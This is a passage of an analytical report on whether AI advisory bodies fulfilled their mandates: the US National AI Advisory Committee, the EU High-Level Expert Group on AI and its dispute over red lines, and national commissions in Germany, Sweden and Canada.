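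The committee had a reasonable excuse for not judging the balance of funding, because it found that the government lacked basic information about its own spending on AI research. This was partly because agencies often don't report AI work inside other projects. The committee proposed that the observatory help agencies label their spending consistently and then identify neglected areas. Its 2025 draft again left the question to others, asking the administration to evaluate investments across the science agencies and have a coordinating body set priorities. Either proposal might have produced the missing review, but the committee did not make even a provisional judgement from the figures it had.

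The excuse is weaker for the strategic plan, which was public. Assessing whether the plan was helping the United States keep its lead required expert judgement more than spending data. In the draft, the committee cited the plan's 2019 update only to support a point about public-private partnerships.

### Law enforcement

Congress also required the committee's chair to set up a subcommittee on AI in law enforcement and gave it four topics to cover. In its year-one report, the committee acknowledged that it had not addressed the subject and left it to this subcommittee. The subcommittee's membership was not settled until April 2023, more than two years after the Act, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. The subcommittee began work that August. The ten members listed in the year-two report included a deputy to Miami's police chief,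 a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, an executive of the data company Palantir and several academics.

| Topic in the statute | Main response | Code |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Bias, including whether facial recognition needs more oversight | Public policies on the use of high-risk AI | Answered, narrowly |
| (B) Security of data, including police access to it | No recommendation of its own | Mentioned |
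| (C) Adoptability: gaining the benefits while limiting abuse | Field testing of police AI tools | Answered |
| (D) Legal standards on privacy, civil rights and disability rights | Public reporting; fewer exemptions from disclosure | Answered, narrowly |

The recommendations cover three of the four topics, but this coding is less certain than the coding for the 13 duties. The recommendations mostly concern general safeguards, such as disclosure and testing, so they don't match the topics neatly.

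Federal agencies disclose their uses of AI in an inventory. Two of the recommendations, from February 2024, would narrow its exemptions for sensitive law enforcement uses and common commercial products. A third would make agencies publish policies for their use of high-risk AI, and a fourth, from May, would add public summaries of that use. These measures would help outsiders see how the police use AI, though disclosure is only part of a legal standard.

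Facial recognition was the only technology Congress named. The subcommittee formed a working group on identification and surveillance, led by Armando Aguilar, the Miami officer. Its members included Benji Hutchinson, an executive of Rank One Computing, which sells facial recognition software. Yet none of the subcommittee's five recommendations has facial recognition in its title. A policy on all high-risk AI would presumably cover facial recognition, so topic A counts as answered. But such a policy does not settle whether facial recognition needs special limits, which was the question in the statute.

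The last recommendation, in September 2024, concerned field testing of AI tools in actual police work. This fits topic C well. A tool that is accurate in a laboratory may do worse with poor images, and officers may trust its results too much.

In the law-enforcement item of the January 2025 draft, the committee instead proposed a White House task force on threats to people's "personal digital safety", such as identity theft, scams, blackmail and stalking. Within a year, it would publish an account of the threats and how likely they were. It would also consider rules on AI tools that create fake nude images, and legal rights for people to control the use of their biometric information.

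These are crimes that people commit with AI, whereas the statute's four topics mostly concern the government's own use of it. The proposal falls under the subcommittee's broad subject, and the committee warned about free speech and excessive criminalisation. But the draft's law-enforcement item has no proposal on police facial recognition, field tests or disclosure, so the new administration would not have learned from it what the subcommittee had recommended over the previous year.

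### Openness and the President's reply

The statute requires the Commerce Department to charter the committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the openness law at issue in the lawsuit over the defence commission. The act requires open meetings, published papers and detailed minutes certified by the committee's chair. It also gives the public the right to submit statements, subject to reasonable rules.

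The Act also requires the President or a delegate to respond to public reports from committees that advise the President. Within a year of receiving a report, they must tell Congress what action they propose or why they propose none. The President doesn't have to accept any of the advice, but most congressional commissions aren't entitled to a response.

A reply to the year-one report would have been due by mid-2024. The committee mentioned no reply in its year-two report. It compiled and published its own list of White House actions that matched its recommendations, but gave no reasons why the White House had not adopted some proposals.

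The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit that campaigns for safeguards on AI, accused the committee of breaking the openness rules, as it recounts in *National AI Advisory Committee (US)*. In a letter of 28 October 2022, CAIDP asked the committee to publish its papers, give the public a meaningful role and set up the overdue law-enforcement subcommittee. It also objected to a contract NIST had announced that July, under which the Institute for Defense Analyses would carry out research and draft reports for the committee to approve.

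CAIDP asked for a formal response by 11 November and does not record receiving one. It does record that, after the letter, the committee posted the four public comments from its October meeting but not those from April. CAIDP later complained that the public had received no information about the proposed recommendations discussed in February 2023. CAIDP also said the committee answered none of the more than 20 questions from the public at another open meeting.

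These are one organisation's allegations, and they vary in strength. If the papers were missing as described, that would conflict directly with the Act's wording on records. The subcommittee was plainly late. The complaint about the contractor is weaker, because the clauses CAIDP quotes do not forbid outside drafting. In its year-one report, the committee credited the content to five working groups of members, so the contractor's share is unclear.

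The committee became more open in its second year, when it met in public almost every month. In a summary of its work headed "Fulfilling our mandate", NAIAC reported interviewing more than 70 experts across 26 public sessions.

### What the White House took up

In its year-two report, the committee paired nine of its proposals with actions by the Biden administration, mostly in the October 2023 executive order on AI. Some pairs are more convincing than others. The committee had asked for a senior AI official in every agency, and the order required chief AI officers. It had also asked for a White House technology council, and the order created a White House council on AI.

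Other pairs match much less closely. The committee had proposed a degree-granting academy for digital civil servants, and the matching action was an instruction to identify where the government most needed AI talent. It had also proposed an international coalition on AI and climate, and the matching action was a plan to share the Energy Department's computing facilities. The ninth pair is based on the views of four individual members.

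The committee also marked its recommendation for an AI Safety Institute as implemented. It had published that recommendation in December 2023, a month after NIST launched the institute. The recommendation therefore cannot have prompted the launch, though it may have helped shape the institute.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so any of these measures that survived needed another basis. The committee again asked for a fully staffed Initiative Office in its draft that month, which suggests that its main advice on management had not been fully followed.

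### A task force with one plan to write

The same Act created the National AI Research Resource Task Force, which had a far narrower job. Universities, small companies and nonprofits often cannot afford the computing power and data that advanced AI research needs. Congress required the task force to produce a roadmap for a shared national resource and asked it to judge whether one was feasible and advisable.

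The task force had 12 members, four each from government, higher education and private organisations, who served until the work was finished. They approved their final report, an implementation plan, in January 2023. NAIAC's first report is dated four months later. NAIAC called the plan a "detailed, feasible path" and urged the White House to carry it out.

The government also acted on the plan more clearly than on most of the committee's own proposals. In the 2023 executive order, the White House launched a pilot of the resource and explicitly tied it to the task force's recommendations. But two years after the plan, the committee was still asking for the pilot to be extended and given more money.

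The task force had one main product to deliver, so it could not easily have left out the main purpose of its mandate, whereas the advisory committee could publish 19 sets of recommendations and still leave three duties unmet. The comparison is not entirely fair to the advisory committee, which had a much broader subject and no natural end to its work. It also had fewer insiders. A third of the task force came from the interagency committee that coordinates federal AI policy.

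### A committee without scheduled meetings

The last appointments the U.S. Department of Commerce is known to have announced were in September 2024, when it added four members. They have three-year terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024), which would take them to September 2027. The first members' terms ran out in 2025 unless Commerce renewed them.

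The 2025 call for new members has led to no visible activity. As of 22 July 2026, NIST's page, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no scheduled meetings and offered the names of current members only on request. NIST was still inviting nominations for both the committee and its subcommittee, and said members might be asked to advise on topics in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including infrastructure and AI diplomacy.

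The committee may already have missed another deadline. The law requires a report at least every three years, so the next was due by mid-2026 if the period runs from the year-one report. If the year-two report counts, the next is due by May 2027, but it is doubtful that a summary of the year's memos and hearings meets the requirement. The committee still exists in law because Congress exempted it from the rule that normally closes an advisory committee after two years unless the government renews it.

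## The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI

Congress wrote the mandates of both American bodies into law. The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had a looser mandate from the European Commission, which set the group up in June 2018. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists it as informal and temporary. The tasks are in the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, issued that March:

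- Recommend next steps on the medium- and long-term challenges and opportunities of AI, for use in EU policy and lawmaking.
- Help the Commission consult more widely through the European AI Alliance, an online forum.
- Propose ethics guidelines "covering issues such as" ten topics, from fairness and safety to the future of work.

In a footnote, the Commission added that the group's work would not bind it to any specific follow-up.

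The call allowed up to 30 members, but the European Commission appointed 52 from nearly 500 applications. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz who belonged to the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. The journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, included lobbying associations and counted 26 members from industry, half the group. They noted that three members had links to the software company SAP, including the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

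Ursula Pachl, a member of the group from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told journalists that the group's composition did not adequately reflect the mandate. The Commission had said it would aim for a balance of expertise and interests. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, argued in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that turning principles into practical steps took engineers, lawyers and companies as well as philosophers.

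### Deadlines and deliverables

| Product | Date in the call | Group's plan, October 2018 | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ethics guidelines | Summer 2018 | December 2018 | 18 December 2018 |
| Final ethics guidelines | Beginning of 2019 | March 2019 | 8 April 2019 |
| Policy and investment recommendations | Summer 2019 | May 2019 | 26 June 2019 |
| Assessment list for companies | None | None | 17 July 2020 |
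| Paper on three sectors | None | None | 23 July 2020 |

The first date in the call was never realistic, because the group did not meet until 27 June 2018. The Commission also contradicted that date in a press release, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*, that scheduled the draft guidelines for the end of the year. At the first meeting, officials told members to expect a presentation of the guidelines in the first quarter of 2019 and final recommendations that summer. The guidelines were eight days late by that timetable, and the recommendations were on time. The group had extended the public consultation on its draft by two weeks, to 1 February.

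Keeping close to the schedule left the group only a few months for its recommendations on regulation, which Pachl was drafting jointly with the head of a technology lobby. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group had stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines in time.

After the group delivered its first two products, the Commission extended its mandate by a year. The group used the time to test the guidelines with companies and other organisations. It then turned the guidelines into a self-assessment checklist and wrote a paper applying its recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing.

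### Coverage of the mandate

The guidelines start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system reaches its results. The group used these to derive seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", each with questions for developers to ask about their own systems. Inside Privacy (2019), a law firm's blog, lists all seven.

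Counting the first two tasks as one item each and the ten topics separately gives 12 items.

| Mandate item | Main response | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Next steps for policy | 33 recommendations | Answered |
| Wider consultation | Over 500 comments on the draft, with a published reply | Answered |
| Fairness; non-discrimination (two items) | Requirement 5: diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Answered |
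| Safety | Requirement 2: technical robustness and safety | Answered |
| Transparency | Requirement 4: transparency | Answered |
| Privacy and data protection | Requirement 3: privacy and data governance | Answered |
| Democracy | Requirement 6: societal and environmental wellbeing | Answered |
| Fundamental rights; dignity (two items) | The four principles, drawn from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights | Answered |
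| Future of work | Requirement 6, as part of social impact | Answered, narrowly |
| Consumer protection | Requirements 4 and 7: explanations and redress | Answered, narrowly |

Coverage is therefore 100 per cent, or 83 per cent if the two narrow answers count only as mentions. The group also delivered its work in the form the Commission had requested, as guidelines and recommendations.

The promised way for organisations to endorse the guidelines formally is harder to find. In the call, the Commission planned to gather commitments from members of the AI Alliance, and in the December draft the group promised that organisations would be able to sign up to the guidelines. After the final version appeared, the digital rights organisation Access Now was still asking the Commission, in *Algorithmic accountability*, to clarify how anyone could do so.

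### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

The group's best-known dispute was over red lines, meaning uses of AI that nobody in Europe should be allowed to pursue, whatever the benefits.

The idea of red lines came up at the first meeting, where members were concerned about military systems, among other uses, and discussed setting limits on "what should and can be done with AI", according to the European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018). Red lines were not among the five themes of a September workshop, according to the Commission's summary, *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018). By 8 October, though, they were the fourth and last part of the planned guidelines, after core values, implementation and a checklist. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann were in charge of this part, according to slides in the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018). Bergmann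 developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. Slides for a lunch the next day with Mariya Gabriel, the responsible EU commissioner, had the same outline.

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and his colleague ran several workshops and agreed on several forbidden areas. These included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that pose as humans. A draft containing a list of this kind leaked. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, by the law firm Freshfields, quoted the draft's description of applications that "should not happen on EU-territory".

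The prohibitions were gone by the time the public was consulted. In AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, the heading was "Critical concerns raised by AI". Under it the members admitted that they had not agreed on how far the listed uses raised concerns at all. The four uses were still there, in weaker terms:

- **Identification without consent.** The group had strong concerns where neither existing law nor core values clearly justified it, but accepted it for purposes such as detecting fraud or terrorist financing.
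- **Covert AI.** People should know that they are dealing with a machine, or be able to find out.
- **Citizen scoring.** Large-scale scoring of people's moral character by public authorities endangers freedom. For scoring in a limited field, such as schools, the group wanted openness and ideally an opt-out.
- **Autonomous weapons.** The group backed a European Parliament resolution calling for a common, legally binding position. It also noted that such weapons might reduce collateral damage.

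A fifth item covered longer-term possibilities, such as conscious machines and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The group called these improbable but potentially very harmful, and added a second notice that its members disagreed about them.

In March 2019 Metzinger told an audience at the European Parliament that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". The final guidelines moved the four concerns from the first chapter to the end of the last one, after a new list of AI's opportunities. Organisations using AI in these ways were to make a careful ethical and legal assessment. The guidelines still had some substance on surveillance. Biometric Update's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI published by European Commission* reported that the group wanted clear conditions for automated identification and a distinction between targeted and mass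 surveillance. Discussion of the longer-term risks shrank to a footnote recording that some members took them seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

### Whether the Commission had asked for red lines

None of the ten topics in the call is a list of forbidden uses, and the Commission did not add one when it explained the mandate at the first meeting. Klöver and Fanta wrote that Metzinger and Bergmann were "initially commissioned" to define the red lines, which could mean that the Commission ordered the work. But the October slides suggest that the group assigned it internally, since one of its vice-chairs, Nozha Boujemaa, coordinated that part of the text.

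So the group itself added the topic of red lines and later weakened it. This report does not code red lines as a dropped mandate item, because the mandate never required them. The closest topic in the mandate is AI's effect on fundamental rights, which the guidelines address without banning anything. A critic can still say that the group failed to settle a question it had itself judged important, but that criticism concerns the quality of the guidelines and does not change their coverage of the mandate.

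### Who wanted the wording changed

Metzinger blamed industry, saying that numerous company representatives pressed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document and that the word "non-negotiable" was removed too. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the journalists. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment and described helping him with passages that were later cut.

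The successive drafts show that the wording changed, but not who insisted on it. The public evidence on that point comes mostly from two members on the losing side, whom the other side chose not to answer. Their account is plausible, but it omits that Bergmann, who helped to draw up the red lines, came from a company, and that the sharpest objections to the section on long-term risks came from academics. Klöver and Fanta reported that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if that section stayed in. Smuha described artificial general intelligence as the clearest case of irreconcilable opinions, both among the members and among the people who commented on the draft.

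Gry Hasselbalch, a member of the group and co-founder of DataEthics.eu, thought it too simple to describe the dispute as industry against civil society, because each camp had competing interests of its own. In *A human centric approach to AI*, Hasselbalch also gave a reason for keeping prohibitions out of the guidelines, writing that citizen scoring and autonomous weapons "need more than an ethics guideline". Hasselbalch wanted the group to address them in its policy recommendations, where it could ask for laws.

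Voluntary guidelines cannot forbid anything, but that doesn't fully explain the change. The group could have condemned a use outright and left the legal ban for later.

When the group's mandate ended, DIGITALEUROPE published *High-Level Expert Group points to lack of skills, data and infrastructure* (2020), in which Bonefeld-Dahl conceded that the process "hasn't always been simple or straightforward" but praised what such a diverse group had achieved. The association reported that existing law mostly protected Europeans well in the three sectors studied and that the larger obstacles were shortages of skills, data and infrastructure, but it did not mention the red lines.

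### The call for a ban in June 2019

Eleven weeks after the guidelines, AI HLEG published its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in which it called on the Commission to ban the mass-scale scoring of citizens. According to Access Now, whose European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, was a member of AI HLEG, the group also wanted stronger limits on biometric technology and specific criteria for drawing red lines.

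The advice on surveillance was less definite. One news report was headlined *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*, but JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) described the surveillance passage as urging caution. Access Now's summary likewise mentions a ban only for scoring. JURIST also reported a proposal for "mandatory self-identification", which would require anyone deploying an AI system to disclose that it is not human. On autonomous weapons, the group urged restrictions and a moratorium on developing offensive ones. All four original red lines therefore came back in some form within three months, and the one on citizen scoring came back as a proposed ban.

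This counts against the view that industry members could block any prohibition. Bonefeld-Dahl and Pachl were jointly responsible for the regulatory part of the recommendations. A possible explanation is that a ban on scoring whole populations would mainly restrict governments, while strict rules on facial recognition would also affect products that companies sell. It also mattered that a recommendation imposes nothing on companies until legislators act on it.

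Hidvegi was still dissatisfied, and said the recommendations lacked "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms". Access Now objected mainly that the group had put the fastest possible uptake of AI ahead of precautions. According to the news report, the scope of the advice was unclear in practice, since companies already tracked their employees' productivity and readers could not tell whether the group wanted that to stop.

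### The charge of "ethics washing"

Metzinger complained more broadly that debates about ethics can be used to delay or replace regulation, a practice known as "ethics washing". In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best text on the subject in the world. In the same article, he dismissed the idea of trustworthy AI as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy. According to Smuha, the group applied the term to the people and processes behind a system as well as to the system, which partly answers this objection.

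Legal scholars had related worries. While the guidelines were still being planned, Ben Wagner warned that they would blur the difference between ethics and rights. The Commission wanted the group to build on an earlier ethics statement that mixed fundamental rights with unrelated aims, such as sustainability, and left out other rights, such as freedom of assembly. The group partly addressed this concern by adding "lawful" to its definition of trustworthy AI in the final version, but it then set legal duties aside and wrote only about the ethical and technical parts.

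Molavi Vasse'i (2019) replied to Smuha in the same law journal with *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and described the guidelines in the subtitle as "A Procrastination of Effective Law Enforcement". Smuha had argued that the checklist was meant to keep voluntary ethics from becoming an empty public-relations exercise. The group had also written in its draft that the guidelines were no substitute for regulation and should not deter it.

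The evidence partly supports both sides. The guidelines did not replace regulation, since the Commission proposed a binding law two years later. But the group suspended its discussion of legislation for months to finish a voluntary text, and nobody can show how much sooner a law would have come otherwise.

### The seven requirements in the AI Act

The Commission welcomed the guidelines in a policy paper on the day they appeared. In February 2020, it published a White Paper on AI. Two months later, two ethicists from the group, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. DIGITALEUROPE, by contrast, thought that both the guidelines and the recommendations had influenced the White Paper.

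The group's influence on the AI Act, which the EU adopted in spring 2024, is easier to demonstrate. The European Commission had said in advance that the seven requirements were guiding its legislation, and Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022) treated the guidelines as the group's key contribution to the Act's development. Recital 27 of the Act, a non-binding explanatory paragraph, cites the 2019 guidelines and sets out all seven requirements.

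Several of them also became legal duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must manage the quality of their data, give users adequate information, allow for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. Environmental wellbeing, part of the sixth requirement, is still largely left to voluntary codes. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028.

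### What became of the red lines in law

EPIC's *Draft EU AI Regulation Would Ban Social Scoring, Limit 'High-Risk' Uses* (2021) reported that the leaked draft of the Commission's proposal already banned social scoring, required that people be told when they are interacting with AI, and required prior authorisation for remote biometric identification. The table shows what happened to the four uses that Metzinger named, up to the final Act.

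| Use | December 2018 draft | April 2019 guidelines | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Danger to freedom; ideally an opt-out | Critical concern | Ban where scoring leads to disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context |
| Identification by facial recognition | Strong concerns without a clear justification | Critical concern, with a call for clear conditions | Ban on real-time use by police in public places, with exceptions; ban on untargeted scraping of facial images for databases |
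| Covert AI | People should know or be able to find out | Critical concern | Duty to disclose, without a ban |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for a binding European position | Critical concern | Outside the Act, which excludes military uses |

The Act thus set binding prohibitions on two of the four topics that the group had softened, and these have applied since February 2025. Both are narrower than a red line in Metzinger's sense. For example, police may still use live facial recognition to look for a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack if they meet the Act's conditions. The ban on scoring is wider than the December draft in one respect, because it covers companies as well as public authorities.

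It is uncertain how much of this the group caused. It probably had some influence, since its June 2019 recommendation asked for the same ban on scoring nearly two years before the Commission's proposal. But Access Now was also urging the Commission from outside the group to set red lines, and the Act bans some practices that were not on Metzinger's list, including AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions.

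The Act even covers some of the long-term risks that had ended up in a footnote. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its recitals list unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves among the risks to consider. The Act does not mention conscious machines, which Metzinger had also wanted the group to take seriously.

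Legislators have since extended the prohibitions to uses that the group did not include among its critical concerns. The July 2026 amendment bans AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and the AI generation of child sexual abuse material. The ban is due to apply from 2 December 2026. It relates to dignity and privacy, which were in the group's mandate, but the problem became widespread only after image generators improved, well after the group disbanded.

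## National bodies in Germany, Sweden, Canada and Australia

The European Commission gave its expert group about a year and then extended the mandate by another year. National timetables have varied more. A study commission of the German parliament worked for two years, Sweden's government allowed its AI Commission almost 19 months, and Canada's AI minister wanted advice from a task force within about a month. Australia appointed a temporary expert group for a few months and planned to follow it with a permanent body.

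The Swedish directive lists its tasks precisely enough to code them one by one. The Canadian mandate is a set of themes and questions, and the German and Australian cases allow only a rougher judgement.

### Germany: 800 pages and 71 dissenting opinions

A study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) lets the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, examine a large subject with outside experts as members. In May 2018, the leaders of the governing parties' parliamentary groups decided to propose one on AI (CSU-Landesgruppe, *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag „Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2018). Their title for it covered social responsibility and economic potential, and social and ecological potential had been added by the time the Bundestag voted on 28 June. Two opposition groups, the FDP and The Left, had joined the governing CDU/CSU and SPD in the resolution (Bartol, *Künstliche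 Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen*, 2018).

The commission first met on 27 September 2018. Half its members were members of parliament and half were experts, according to *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2018), a statement by Röspel, an SPD member of the commission. On 28 October 2020 the 38 members presented a report of more than 800 pages (Röspel, *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, 2020). In their summary of the commission's work, Schröder and Röspel (2020), who were both members, counted 94 meetings and 71 dissenting opinions.

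This report gives no coverage percentage for the German commission because the aims in the commission's title are so broad that its 800-page report was almost certain to address each of them. The members' statements about what they left out are more informative.

The dissents are less useful for this purpose than their number suggests, because a dissent can mean either that the majority ignored a question or that the minority disliked its answer. One dissent from the work group on the economy is of the second kind. The group's interim summary, Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019), discusses support for start-ups, spaces for trying out ideas quickly, ambitious "moonshot" projects and shared pools of industrial data. A minority added in a footnote that AI deserved support only if it served the common good. The group had plainly dealt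 with how to promote AI, but the majority had left out the condition that the minority wanted.

Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), the summary from the group on work, education and research, gives clearer evidence of an omission. The group's members complained that they had too little time, and left the future of social security to another body. Under the item codes, that topic counts as passed on. The omission matters because the commission has social responsibility in its title and Germany funds much of its social insurance from wages, which automation could reduce. The group did publish findings on related questions. It reported, for instance, that only 6 per cent of German companies were using AI in 2020, and it considered the technology too varied and fast-moving for detailed rules.

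This report leaves military use uncoded for Germany and does not count it as dropped. The commission divided its work among groups on the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. None had defence in its name, but a group's name is weak evidence of what its members discussed.

Unlike the American advisory committee, members of the Bundestag could put written questions to the government and expect an answer. Before the final report appeared, the Greens asked what ministers had done with the recommendations from the commission's first half. In the preamble to their question, reprinted in the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, they argued that a study commission can only have an effect if the government takes up its recommendations, examines them carefully and carries them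 out promptly where possible. The government had to reply, but its answer came too early to cover the final report.

### Sweden: a roadmap seven months early

The Swedish government set up its AI Commission on 7 December 2023 and asked for a final report by 1 July 2025. The government's founding directive, *Förstärkt AI-förmåga i Sverige* (Regeringen, 2023), makes it easy to check whether the commission did what was required. The seven-page document divides the work into five fields and lists tasks for each, most of them beginning with "analyse" or "propose".

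The directive also barred the commission from making proposals about the school system, though the commission could consider what AI might mean for schools, including the risk that new tools would not suit children's cognitive development.

Carl-Henric Svanberg, a company chairman, led the 11-member commission. It published its main product, a roadmap with 75 proposals, on 26 November 2024, 217 days ahead of the deadline and after less than 12 months of work. A supplementary report followed in February 2025 with the impact assessment that Swedish rules require. According to that supplement (AI-kommissionen, 2025), the commissioners had concluded that political leadership was among the biggest weaknesses in Swedish AI, because nobody was planning or coordinating. They therefore reported early and wrote the roadmap as the basis of a national strategy that the government could adopt.

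They supported this by citing Sweden's fall in the Global AI Index from 15th place in 2020 to 25th in 2024, and its rank of 57th out of 83 countries on the index's measure of political governance. One index is weak evidence for a national emergency, particularly since a country can fall in a ranking while improving. Still, Sweden's low rank for governance does fit the commission's complaint about leadership.

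The table compares the directive's 11 firm tasks with the commission's account of its work. It leaves out tasks that the directive required only "if needed", such as drafting legislation.

| Task in the directive | Main response | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen AI research environments | Excellence centres, postdoctoral posts, visiting researchers | Answered |
| Strengthen AI in higher education, including non-technical courses | Research schools across all subjects; training for university teachers | Answered |
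| Decide whether and how the state should support AI infrastructure | Measures on computing power, telecoms and data | Answered |
| Influence international rules on AI | – | Uncoded |
| Define Sweden's role in international AI bodies | – | Uncoded |
| Develop the use of AI in public administration | A shared "AI workshop" for the public sector | Answered |
| Attract investment and venture capital | A chapter on innovation, entrepreneurship and venture capital | Answered |
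| Promote AI-driven innovation | The same chapter | Answered |
| Describe AI's uses for security and for protecting democratic debate | Security as one part of the plan; public education about AI's risks | Answered, narrowly |
| Identify security questions that need more research | – | Uncoded |
| Assess the costs and consequences of the proposals | An overview | Answered, narrowly |

The commission's roadmap answers at least eight of its 11 tasks, or 73 per cent. The commission's summary lists ten parts of a working Swedish AI system, from electricity to leadership, but not international rule-making or a research agenda for security. Their omission from the summary doesn't show that they are absent from the roadmap's 75 proposals, so they stay uncoded. If the roadmap answers all three remaining tasks, coverage rises to 100 per cent. If it answers none of them and the two narrow answers count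 only as mentions, coverage falls to 55 per cent.

### What the Swedish commission gave up for speed

Finishing early reduced the depth of the commission's work more than its breadth, most clearly in the impact assessment. The government had asked the commission to quantify costs and effects as far as possible, but allowed it to fit the analysis to the nature of its proposals. The commission used that allowance fully. It said it would provide only an overview because it had so many proposals, and several needed further study before they could take a precise form or become finished bills. Its section on costs has separate entries for five kinds of measure: excellence centres, posts for postdoctoral and visiting researchers, research schools, the AI workshop, and co-funding for projects under an EU digital programme.

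The commission took its estimates of the benefits from other sources. The digital agency and the consultancy McKinsey calculated in 2020 that AI could save the Swedish public sector about 140 billion kronor a year, a figure the government had already quoted in the commission's directive. A consultancy working for Google, which sells generative AI, forecast that full adoption of the technology could raise annual GDP by about 9 per cent within ten years, against 2 per cent if adoption is delayed. The commission conceded that nobody could say exactly how its proposals matched the assumptions in these studies. The figures therefore show that the benefits might be large, but not what any of the 75 proposals is worth.

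Fackförbundet ST (2025), a union for government employees, argued in its formal comments to the government that the commission should have used the time it had left. The union pointed out that the deadline was still months away and that the commission had treated several questions only superficially. The staffing dates partly support this criticism. Three of the commission's five secretaries left in November 2024, the month the roadmap was published, with seven months of the mandate remaining. The commission had evidently decided that the roadmap completed its main work.

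The union also objected to the commission's criticism of Sweden's administrative model, an issue in which the union has its own interest. Under this model, agencies are independent, ministers may not direct them in individual cases, and the constitution protects local self-government. The commission blamed the model for isolated, piecemeal decisions about AI and thought it made coordination difficult or even impossible when an event affects the whole system. The union answered that the model guarantees impartial decisions taken close to citizens, and accused the commission of lacking a basic understanding of the democratic values behind it.

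Both could be right. Small municipalities probably do struggle to test AI tools on their own, and central control would still have drawbacks. But under its directive, the commission had to examine how the use of AI in public administration could develop. Since it blamed the constitutional set-up, it needed to explain more fully what Sweden would lose by changing that set-up. It could have done this in the months it left unused.

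The commission defended its approach by arguing that a thorough report in July 2025 might have been less useful than a rougher one in November 2024. It said its proposals depend on each other. For example, public bodies with plenty of computing power still cannot use AI well without good data. In the commission's view, the government therefore needed the whole outline quickly and could fill in the details later. This argument is reasonable up to a point, but leaving the details for later moves work from the commission to the government.

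### What the Swedish government did next

The government has since done part of that work. In Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försäkringskassan och Skatteverket att utreda förutsättningarna för en AI-verkstad*, it instructed the social insurance and tax agencies to study the conditions for a shared AI workshop. This instruction is the firmest link between a proposal and an official action, since it refers to the commission's report and gives similar reasons, including the shortage of skills in smaller agencies and the uneven resources of municipalities and regions.

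Sweden now also has the national AI strategy that the commission asked for, and its goal is a place among the world's top ten AI nations. The commission had proposed using the Global AI Index to track progress but warned against making a better ranking the aim. *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (Regeringen, 2026), a government directive of 3 September 2026, cites the top-ten goal and orders an inquiry into the legal conditions for using AI and outside cloud services in public agencies. The inquiry takes up the legal uncertainty that the commission had named as an obstacle but had not resolved.

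In September 2024, two months before the roadmap, the government asked a different inquiry to work out how Swedish law should adapt to the EU's AI Act (Regeringen, *Trygg och tillförlitlig användning av AI*, 2024). This large subject was outside the remit of the AI Commission, whose directive only required it to follow the EU negotiations and take them into account.

### Canada: a one-month sprint

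Canada allowed far less time. In September 2025 Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, announced an AI Strategy Task Force as part of a 30-day "national sprint". The innovation department (ISED) lists 28 members under eight themes on its page *AI Strategy Task Force*. It asked them to consult their networks and provide "actionable insights and recommendations". It also put 26 questions to both the task force and the public, three or four on each theme.

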